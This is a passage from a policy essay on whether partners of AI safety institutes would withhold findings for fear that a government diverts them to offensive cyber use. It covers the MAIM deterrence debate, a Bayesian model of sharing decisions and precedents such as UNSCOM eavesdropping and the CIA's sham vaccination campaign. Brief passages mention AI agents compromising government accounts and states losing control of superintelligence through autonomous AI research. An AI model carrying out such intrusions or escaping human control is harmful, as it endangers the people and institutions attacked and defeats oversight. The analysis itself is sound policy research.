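There is also evidence of US military preparations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security says that eight leading AI companies agreed in May to provide their systems for the military's classified networks. In September the Pentagon was about to publish a cyber strategy that emphasised offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes an Army task force that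 has mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of AI agents for defence.

The German technology site heise gives a more suspicious account of American policy. According to its article *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA and other agencies will find software flaws under the June executive order on AI security and then decide whether and when anyone repairs them. The order's stated aim is to repair flaws, but if heise is right, the agencies could leave a flaw in widely used software unrepaired and exploit it against any organisation that runs the software, including a foreign AI company.

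Hackers linked to China already use AI in attacks. According to Lee, TeamT5 saw state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for reconnaissance and malware development. Lee also describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days and compromised at least 85 Taiwanese government accounts. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was behind it. These attacks targeted governments and, in the July case, energy companies, so they are not evidence that either side has used AI to attack a rival's AI developers.

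On 19 September 2026, Trump announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the newest branch of the American military. The comparison suggested a military organisation, but ABC News, in *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026), notes that its tasks were unclear and that a new branch of the armed forces would need an act of Congress. Curi (2026), in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, reports that the announcement surprised Trump's advisers and connects it with a domestic argument in which Trump was trying to portray people who wanted to slow AI down as "doomers". Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump Announces New "AI Force"*, collects early reactions, including an industry representative's fear that the Pentagon would try to dominate the technology.

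The Super Intelligence Force, the coordinating body under intelligence director Jay Clayton, followed on 4 October. It appears to be the AI Force under a new name, in line with Trump's order on what to call AI. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office among its leaders. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not state any role for the group in operations against foreign developers, but foreign governments may still notice that the intelligence director runs it.

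### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for sabotage, which it presents as a way to keep the peace. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

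Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop weapons that no rival could withstand, perhaps even ones that made nuclear deterrence useless. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would feel threatened in either case and would rather disable the project than wait. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do so fairly easily, because the work depends on huge data centres that are hard to protect. A government that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail, and so has less reason to attempt one.

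"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rival states already deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and that governments should make this standoff more stable. It proposes that rivals tell each other which activities they consider intolerable and how their responses would escalate. The main activity it aims to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next.

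MAIM requires far more knowledge of the other side than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival succeeds. It therefore has to know how close the rival is and be able to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs an ordinary chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues propose starting with espionage by intelligence agencies. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site complied with agreed limits, though they call this idea speculative.

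A government could use safety findings to answer many of the same questions. A capability estimate for an unreleased model shows how far a project has got, and better elicitation makes the estimate more reliable. An incident report may reveal how much research the company leaves to its AI systems and how well it guards them. Hendrycks and colleagues assign information gathering to spies and inspectors, so this use of safety findings is an inference from what the strategy needs. But an agency ordered to carry out the strategy would have a strong reason to ask an AI safety institute for its files.

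Frontier Security Institute, which aims to be a clearinghouse for AI companies' safety findings, is an affiliate of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Because Hendrycks co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a foreign government that had read the paper might suspect a connection between the service and sabotage. The affiliation does not mean that the service would support sabotage. Companies would supply its material voluntarily, and the US government could use it simply to protect them.

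### Objections and the reply

The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that states cannot observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. Analysts can count chips and data centres, but R1 owed much of its success to better algorithms, which are harder to see. Progress may also come too suddenly to respond to, or take place in many laboratories at once. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the US might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack without cause. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Each side would be tempted to strike first because it would know that the other might strike on poor evidence. Spying to monitor a rival could also turn into stealing its technology, so each side would have reason to treat the other's monitoring as part of the race.

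If this objection is right, intelligence agencies have more reason to want safety findings, because tests of the model would reveal a capability that came from a better algorithm even when the number of chips had not changed.

Wildeford and Delaney focus on escalation. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which improvement should provoke a response. Sabotage might fail, or the victim might retaliate. They note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and if American leaders expect this, China's threat of sabotage will not deter them. Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND add that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded,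 so it has little reason to give in.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered these critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself. In their view, states would spy on and threaten each other's projects even without MAIM, which would at least give them agreed steps and a reason to accept verification. They reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation because MAIM works by disrupting a project in advance and doesn't depend on identifying an attacker. They also think red lines can be somewhat vague. The US has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

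The reply is convincing about red lines, since deterrence often works without precise ones, but it is weaker on observability. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, and object only to blaming MAIM for it. They hope verification will improve visibility, but it is still at an early stage and rivals would have to agree to it. Until verification is in place, states would depend on espionage.

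In answer to Rehman and colleagues, they argue that the threat is useful even against a state determined to continue, because it can push that state towards less risky methods than a recursion. This would require even more detailed knowledge, since a rival could reward safer methods only if it knew which methods the developer was using. Satellite images of a data centre would not show that, so the rival would need information from inside the company. In China's case, some of the best information about American projects may be in the files of CAISI and its partner agencies, which would make those files a target for Chinese spies.

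## Why suspicion of offensive use reduces sharing

Suspicion of diversion alone can lead a partner to withhold findings, because it has to decide what to share before it knows what the recipient will do, and it may never find out. Its decision depends on what it would gain by sharing, what it would lose if the finding reached the wrong people, and how likely it thinks that is. A simple model based on these three factors shows which findings a suspicious partner would probably stop sharing first.

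### A model of the decision to share

Suppose country B's institute has a finding it could share with country A's. B's gain from sharing is b, since A might check the result, help to fix the problem or send something useful in return. If A's government diverts the finding to offensive use, B suffers a loss, L. B believes the probability of diversion is p, so its expected loss is p × L, and it shares when b is larger than that. This means B shares when p is below b/L, the highest risk of diversion it will accept for that finding.

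The numbers in the table are illustrative. They show how the model works and are not estimates for any real institute.

| Item | Gain (b) | Loss if diverted (L) | Threshold (b/L) | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing method | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | Share | Share |
| Safeguard weakness | 6 | 60 | 0.1 | Share | Withhold |
| Security incident report | 5 | 200 | 0.025 | Withhold | Withhold |

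L rises with how much a finding would help someone attack or steal from a particular company.

B starts out fairly trusting and puts the chance of diversion at 1 in 20. Its expected loss from sharing is then 0.25 for the method, 3 for the weakness and 10 for the incident report, so it shares only the first two.

Now A moves several senior people from its institute into an office run by its intelligence director. There may be an innocent reason, but B thinks such a move is three times as likely if A diverts findings as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, B multiplies the odds of diversion by three, from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 0.136. The expected loss from sharing the weakness rises to about 8.2, more than the gain of 6, so B stops sharing it. The expected loss from sharing the method is still only about 0.7, so B keeps sharing that. B never shared the incident report.

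B's total gain from the items it shares has fallen from 10 to 4, although the two institutes still meet and exchange methods. It would take four independent events of this kind in total to push p above 0.8 and stop the exchange of methods too. The model therefore predicts that cooperation loses its most useful content well before it ends.

That prediction assumes that the most useful findings are also the most dangerous to share. This is often true, but there are exceptions, such as UK AISI's Inspect software, which helps other institutes without revealing any company's secrets.

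The result also depends on how close B already was to a threshold. If the staff move had been only twice as likely under diversion as without it, p would have risen to 0.095 and B would have kept sharing the weakness. A minor reorganisation can therefore lead one partner to stop sharing while another continues.

### Judging the whole government

B can't see what happens to a finding inside A's government, and the absence of a scandal is only weak evidence that A isn't diverting findings. Suppose that any diversion had a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year. A year without a scandal would then be 95 percent as likely with diversion as without it. Ten such years would lower B's estimate of the probability of diversion only from 0.05 to about 0.03, and B would need fifteen before it was willing to share the incident report.

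B therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how A's intelligence agencies behave elsewhere and whether A's leaders respect legal limits. Even entirely trustworthy staff at A's institute won't reassure B much if B is worried about officials the staff can't control.

Intelligence agencies already judge each other this way. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) reports that the heads of the Dutch civilian and military services now decide case by case what to tell the United States. "That we sometimes don't tell things anymore, that is true," said Peter Reesink, head of the military service. The article links their caution to President Trump firing officials for disloyalty and using lawsuits to pressure journalists, judges and universities. In the article, neither director accuses an American agency of misusing a particular Dutch report.

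A British decision the same autumn is a closer example of the problem of diversion. For years Britain had helped the US find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the Coast Guard could stop them and arrest their crews. In September 2025 the American military began destroying such boats instead. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reports that British officials believed the strikes were illegal and worried that the US might use British intelligence to choose targets, so Britain stopped sharing it. The article gives no confirmed case of the US doing so. Britain wanted to avoid complicity in the killings, so the loss L need not be harm to the partner's own companies or networks.

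The public learned of the pause more than a month after it began. AI safety institutes could also withhold findings without announcing it, so a lack of public complaints is poor evidence that they share everything.

Canada reacted more mildly. It kept working with the US Coast Guard but said it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes. Colombia went much further. Himes and Castro (2025), Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, quote an order from its president, Gustavo Petro, suspending all communications with American security agencies for as long as the strikes continued. The order doesn't fit the prediction that partners withdraw the most sensitive items first. It was a public protest, and the model doesn't account for the possibility that a government may also withhold harmless information to apply pressure.

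The Dutch and British decisions both concern intelligence agencies, whose secrets differ from an AI safety institute's findings. But the doubts may well spread to the institutes, because a British official deciding how far to trust CAISI must judge the same American government. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes American allies as reassessing their intelligence needs and vulnerabilities and tending towards greater autonomy.

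### Incentives inside a government

A government that could lose its partners' trust through diversion has a reason to forbid it, but the unit that wants the finding may still favor diversion. Suppose diverting the finding would bring an offensive unit a gain of 10, future cooperation with the partner is worth 100, and the chance that the partner finds out is 5 percent. The expected loss is then only 5, so the unit diverts the finding. Although cooperation is worth ten times as much as the finding, the expected loss would exceed the gain only if the chance of discovery were above 10 percent.

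This calculation assumes that the unit cares about the whole loss. Much of it would probably fall on the institute, whose foreign colleagues would stop sending results. If q were 0.3, the expected loss to the country would be 30, and diversion would clearly not be worthwhile. A unit that bore only a tenth of the loss would expect to lose 3 and would go ahead. Even if discovery were certain, the unit would lose no more than it gained.

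The Caribbean case shows that withholding intelligence can also harm work that the sharing country supports. Britain usually sent its intelligence to a task force in Florida that works with partner nations against the drug trade. Britain was willing to help with seizures and arrests, but the task force lost access to the intelligence because of the strikes.

B can work through the same incentives. Even if it thinks well of A's government, it knows that some unit might find diversion worthwhile, so it has little reason to put p near zero. Its caution could then make diversion more likely. Suppose q is 0.2. A unit bearing the full loss would expect to lose 20 and would leave the finding alone. If B has already withdrawn so much that cooperation is worth only 40, the expected loss falls to 8, and diversion becomes worthwhile. But a partner that shares less also leaves less to divert, which reduces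 G. Either effect could be stronger in this model.

Real agencies are also less single-minded than the unit in this example. They answer to lawyers and ministers, and they depend on foreign partners themselves. An agency that receives valuable intelligence from B may bear much of the loss if B finds out.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for what institutes should share. Thurnherr would have the British and American institutes share information with the Network by default unless a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security, or the information might belong to a company. If either condition applies, they would withhold the information from the Network for now. They would decide unclear cases individually.

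Thurnherr's safest tier, "No Brainers", contains lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, evaluation software, and definitions of an AI incident. The "Gray Area" includes preliminary research, capability forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, and test results for models already on the market. "High Trust" information includes reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies, results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, and proprietary material such as model parameters.

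B treats the incident report much the same way in both schemes, withholding it even when B is fairly trusting. Among testing methods, Thurnherr would share broad standards freely but is more cautious about detailed elicitation methods, which malicious actors could also use. An L of 5 is therefore too low for a powerful elicitation technique. With an L of 50, B would stop sharing the technique at a threshold of 0.08, the same as for the safeguard weakness.

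Thurnherr doesn't list safeguard weaknesses separately, but they would presumably appear in evaluation results. Thurnherr treats these results as less sensitive once the model is on the market, partly because sharing them is then less likely to upset the developer. However, the risk of diversion can make an unrepaired weakness more sensitive after release, because an attacker can then use it to reach the data of the model's customers.

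The two approaches differ because Thurnherr mainly worries about leaks and losing AI companies' trust. More recipients mean more chances of a leak, so Thurnherr suggests institutes might share some High Trust information with individual trusted allies. This would help less against diversion, because that risk depends on who the recipient is. Britain's most obvious partner for such an exchange is the United States, which also has some of the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

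Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, reach a similar ordering for countries that trust each other much less. They consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They judge shared protocols and research on verification (ways to confirm claims about an AI system) easier to cooperate on than evaluations or infrastructure. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals little. Joint testing may require each side to give the other access to its evaluation systems and the AI models under test, which a dishonest partner could tamper with.

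Bucknall and colleagues also think rivals could agree on a definition of an AI incident, and Thurnherr puts such definitions in the safest tier. So institutes could agree on what counts as an incident and still keep their own incidents secret.

This would disappoint many researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared incident reporting as one of the few priorities that cut across all its research areas. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, recommends that any system for sharing incidents and vulnerabilities have enforceable rules on how the information is handled and used, and warns that misuse of such a system could undermine trust and increase risk. Rules on use would lower p if partners believed that recipients obeyed them, but a partner that can't observe diversion can't easily check whether the recipient does.

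### The disclosure dilemma

Governments faced this kind of choice long before AI. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe the "disclosure dilemma" a state faces when it has secret evidence that someone has broken an international rule. Publishing the evidence could bring the offender to justice, but could also reveal how the state got it. For example, when Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned what their enemies could see and were able to destroy mass graves.

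They find that states usually respond by keeping quiet, even when they support the cause. The United States helped set up and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, yet at first refused to give it intelligence linking top leaders to the atrocities. It shared important evidence only after the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential material. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not share them, even though publicity would have helped other countries act.

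A trusted international body can ease the dilemma by receiving the evidence in confidence, checking it, and publishing only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of international organisations have a process for handling confidential information. The best evidence that such protection works comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compiled data on intelligence disclosures and found that states shared more after the agency became better at protecting the intelligence it received. The number of undeclared nuclear facilities also fell. Both results suggest that the harm governments expect from sharing affects what they do, which is an assumption of the sharing model.

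The protection doesn't have to be perfect. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. The members used the systems anyway because most other countries still couldn't get in.

These cases differ in a major way from sharing among AI safety institutes. Carnegie and Carson are mostly concerned with information that spreads beyond the body that received it, but when a finding is diverted to offensive use, the harm comes from the government that received it. The IAEA has no cyber force of its own, whereas an institute that shares a finding with CAISI is sharing it with part of the US government. Better security at CAISI wouldn't keep out officials who are entitled to see the files.

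Inspections also draw on intelligence, and Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements despite the risks to both sides. This makes it hard to separate inspectors from spies completely, even when everyone wants to.

Research on arms control deals more directly with the risk that a recipient will misuse information. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a formal model in which one state may secretly arm and another wants to check. In the model, an inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. The model allows for inspectors who are spies, and Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspections in the 1990s partly because it feared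 such spying. A state that is not secretly arming may therefore refuse inspection too, just as an institute with nothing to hide may refuse to share its findings.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare their largest AI training runs. Records of chip use could show whether a run exceeded the limit, but they could also reveal a laboratory's schedule or the weak points in a country's computing supply. Each country would also have to consider what its rival might later learn from the stored records with better AI.

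Daley's point shows a limitation of the sharing model, which considers each item separately. A capability estimate, a list of test dates and a description of a method may each be harmless, yet an analyst may be able to combine them to work out when a company will release its next AI model and how good it will be. If B takes this into account, it will set L for ordinary items higher than the values in the table, and suspicion will start to affect routine exchanges sooner.

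### Allies that spy on each other

The history of spying among allies fits the model poorly. In 2013, documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Zawilska-Florczuk and Frymark, in *The NSA*, describe the largest crisis of confidence between Germany and the United States since the Iraq war, but report that Germany still wanted close cooperation because American intelligence had better technology. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes intelligence cooperation between the US and its allies after Snowden's disclosures as "uninterrupted and increasing".

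Other cases look similar. According to DW's *Danish secret service helped US spy on Merkel* (2021), Germany's neighbour Denmark helped the NSA spy on German leaders. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Judy Asks Should America Spy on Its Allies* (2014), says that Israel was caught running an agent in American naval intelligence in the 1980s, and that this had limited effect on the two countries' wider relations.

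One answer is that Germany's b was very high. A government that depends on American warnings about terrorism might gain 50 from an exchange and lose 60 if it were misused, so it would continue unless it thought misuse more than 83 percent likely. This is plausible, but if we can choose b after seeing what a country did, the model will fit anything. We need separate evidence of how much the partner depends on the exchange. There is some for Britain, since UK AISI needs access to American AI models to do much of its work. Britain may therefore keep sharing with CAISI at a level of suspicion that would make a less dependent partner stop.

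A better answer is that tapping an ally's phone isn't diversion of shared information. The NSA didn't need anything Germany had shared to listen to Merkel, so Germany could not have protected her phone by sharing less. Withholding does protect a partner against the misuse of its own information, and Britain withheld information in the Caribbean because it feared such misuse.

Broad descriptions of cooperation may also leave out what happens to individual items. Two agencies can exchange more reports every year while each withholds the few it considers most sensitive. The Dutch directors described something like this, and outsiders know about it only because the directors chose to talk to a newspaper.

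The objection does refute the simpler claim that cooperation between institutes would collapse if one government caught another spying. The cases from Germany and Israel suggest that a collapse is unlikely, at least between countries that need each other.

### Open-weight models

A partner's suspicion matters less when anyone can run the tests. CAISI, for example, didn't need DeepSeek's consent to test its models. If A's intelligence agency would find a weakness on its own nine times out of ten, B adds only a tenth of the danger by sharing it. The effective loss on the safeguard weakness then falls from 60 to 6 and the threshold rises to 1, so B can share it almost regardless of what it thinks of A.

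Coe and Vaynman found a similar pattern in arms control. The most successful agreement between the world wars limited only the building of large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without inspections. By analogy, suspicious governments should find it easiest to cooperate on open-weight models. The Network's first joint test, of Meta's Llama 3.1, fits this expectation, although the institutes may simply have wanted an easy first exercise.

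The objection therefore narrows the theoretical model's scope but does not refute it. Testers cannot learn about a break-in at an AI company, or about the company's next model, by downloading one it has already released. They also cannot download closed models, which include many of the leading American ones. In all these cases, institutes still depend on what others are willing to tell them.

### Altered results

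If B is suspicious, it could also share a misleading report, either one that leaves out the dangerous details or one that is false. If institutes did this often, they would still seem to be sharing plenty while what they shared became less valuable, and the model would be too simple because it only lets B share or withhold.

Leaving out details, called scrubbing, is common in intelligence work, and Carnegie and Carson identify two problems with it. The recipient often needs the missing details to do anything useful, and it can't judge whether the claim is true without them. A report that B has broken an AI model's safeguards, with no account of how, warns A's institute of a problem but doesn't help it test other models for the same flaw. In the sharing model, scrubbing reduces both L and b. It makes sense when b falls less than L, as it might for a general warning to hospitals.

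Falsifying results is riskier for B than withholding them. If A can run the same test, it may discover the lie and distrust everything B sends afterwards. B also has little need to lie, because the Network's members promised to share results only "as appropriate", so B can withhold them without breaking a rule. B has the most reason to falsify results when A can't check them but would notice if it received nothing, for instance after a joint test of an unreleased model. Bucknall and colleagues point to research on verifiable audits, which would let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate.

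It can also be hard to tell why information is being withheld. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union its companies' cost data, saying that disclosure would help their competitors. Carnegie and Carson note that the EU couldn't tell whether this was the real reason or whether South Korea was hiding a violation. When one AI safety institute withholds a finding from another, the second likewise can't tell whether the first distrusts it, has promised a developer confidentiality, or just hasn't finished the work.

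## What happened when other safety and inspection work was used for spying

AI safety institutes have existed only since 2023, so most of the evidence about diversion comes from older fields. Governments have used weapons inspections and a vaccination campaign to spy, and critics accuse them of using an encryption standard and reports of software flaws in the same way. The evidence varies in quality, from admissions by the governments responsible to one accusation by a government with much to hide.

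### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear sites, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), looked for the rest. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent by national governments, which also paid them.

Iraq hid weapons and documents from the inspectors. The security forces responsible also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening to one would hear the other. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a January 1999 Washington Post report on what followed, based on American and UN officials. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved eavesdropping missions. Inspectors carried shop-bought scanners and recorders into Iraq, and analysts in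 Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. Ekeus told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the work might also produce information useful for tracking Hussein.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. New automatic equipment sent the intercepts by satellite to the NSA, and American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy the parts they considered relevant to banned weapons. They kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Hussein's government. UNSCOM could no longer tell what it was missing. Israel had given it complete transcripts, but the NSA provided only partial ones, and some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

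American officials confirmed the operation in January 1999, having earlier denied using such intelligence for their own purposes. They described the extra material as a bonus that did not depart from UNSCOM's mandate, and said it had been of little value against the Iraqi government. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that the material helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998. Whether or not the material was useful, the United States kept intelligence gathered through an inspection for its own use, and officials defended this only by claiming a right to do so.

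The evidence for a second operation is weaker. In March 1999 the Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and their purpose was unrelated to banned weapons. That would be a much worse abuse than the first operation, which UNSCOM's chairman had approved. But the Post relied on unnamed officials, and the White House did not confirm the details. Its spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

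Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and all monitoring on 31 October, months before newspapers reported the eavesdropping, so the reports did not cause the bans. Iraq may already have suspected the eavesdropping, since its officials used code words on the radio. Coe and Vaynman's view that Iraq acted partly out of fear of spying is therefore plausible, though Iraq also had old weapons programmes to conceal and wanted sanctions lifted.

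The reports further damaged UNSCOM's standing in the Security Council. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and in December 1999 the council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). In *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, Britain's official Iraq Inquiry attributes the decision to allegations that UNSCOM was not impartial and that Western agencies had used it to spy.

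UNMOVIC hired its staff differently. Its organisational plan, published as a note to the Security Council (United Nations, 2000), made most inspectors UN employees, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter bars from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. Government-paid experts could take part only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Hans Blix, the new chairman, also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors. In *Anticipating Inspections*, an interview with Arms Control Today, he said that a single specialist would receive it and that UNMOVIC would give nothing in return. Anyone found working for another agency would have to leave. Blix conceded that UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence agencies what it was interested in, and such requests can themselves reveal information.

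Despite the new rules, Iraq refused to accept the resolution that created UNMOVIC. The Iraq Inquiry attributes this to the resolution's terms, which offered no certain end to sanctions. Inspectors returned only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade, and left shortly before the invasion in March 2003. Their return is poor evidence that independent staff can restore trust, because the threat of invasion gave Iraq a much stronger reason to let them in.

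### Iran and the IAEA

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes as its reasons.

Iranian officials have also accused the IAEA of helping their enemies. In January 2012, after assassins killed a scientist in Tehran, an Iranian diplomat at the UN suggested that the killers had used information from the agency's interviews. Iranian officials repeated such charges after Israel killed more scientists in 2025. No public evidence shows that the agency gave anyone a scientist's name.

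The IAEA's work could help an attacker even without a leak. The agency's reports to its member states, which include the United States and Israel, describe how much enriched uranium Iran has and what its plants can do. Both countries also have satellites and spies, so it is unclear how much the reports added to their planning. But Iran could reasonably conclude that declaring a site to inspectors had not protected it from bombs and might have made it easier to find.

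The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report in which Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. Iran had also written to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit what inspectors learn. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador told the agency's board that month that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect.

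The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said in a joint statement that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the previous quarter, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes left undamaged. It had lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which could supply as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally verify such a stock every month. The agency also didn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the strikes began.

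It is very hard to tell whether Iran's suspicion is real or a pretext, because it would act the same way in either case. Whether a government feared another attack or wanted to keep open the option of a bomb, it would hide its surviving uranium and admit inspectors to Bushehr, where they would learn little of military value. Iran's complaint about confidentiality may be sincere, but Iran puts much more weight on the threat of bombing when it explains why it will not cooperate.

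### The vaccination campaign in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To confirm this, it wanted to compare DNA from the children there with DNA from bin Laden's dead sister. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign. Afridi hired health workers who did not know its real purpose. The campaign began in March 2011 in a poor neighbourhood, then moved to the compound's suburb. A nurse apparently got inside the compound, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained the DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July. The US defence secretary confirmed Afridi's role the following January.

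The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. After the sham vaccination campaign was exposed, they cited it as evidence that vaccinators were spies.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured how vaccination changed after the news broke. It used household surveys covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the vaccination recorded on a card. Most children who receive a first polio dose do so within three months of birth, so parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly made the decision before the news broke. Parents of children born after July 2011 made it afterward.

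Comparing these two groups alone would be misleading, because vaccination rates might have changed for other reasons. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore also compared districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties in the 2008 election. They assumed that parents in districts with more support heard more Taliban propaganda or were readier to believe it. Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the vaccination rate rose by 2 percentage points between the earlier and later births in one district and fell by 3.8 points in a district with more Islamist support. The estimated effect would be the difference between those changes, a fall of 5.8 points.

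Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that for each standard deviation of additional Islamist support, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. The shares for measles and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. These are relative declines of 12 to 20 percent. In the journal version (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022), they report that vaccination fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to those at the 10th.

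The result is convincing because the districts were not diverging before July 2011, and because the authorities held about as many vaccination drives in Islamist districts as elsewhere. Parents in those districts also became less likely to consult formal doctors about a sick child. So the change seems to have come from parents refusing vaccines rather than from a shortage. The study can't be used to estimate the effect on Pakistan as a whole, though. If vaccination had fallen by the same amount in every district, comparing them would have shown no effect from the CIA's actions.

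The evidence on disease is weaker. After the disclosure, each standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, close to the average of 0.9. But the later data come from 2011 and 2014. Between those years, militants killed dozens of health workers and banned vaccination in some areas, and the violence could explain part of the increase in 2014.

Propaganda seems to have caused much of the fall in vaccination. Vaccination fell furthest where people distrusted the mainstream media, which had covered the ruse widely. Polio vaccination also fell by about 3 points more for girls than for boys, which fits the sterilisation rumour and has nothing to do with espionage. The CIA's ruse may therefore have mattered mostly because it made the Taliban's other claims more believable.

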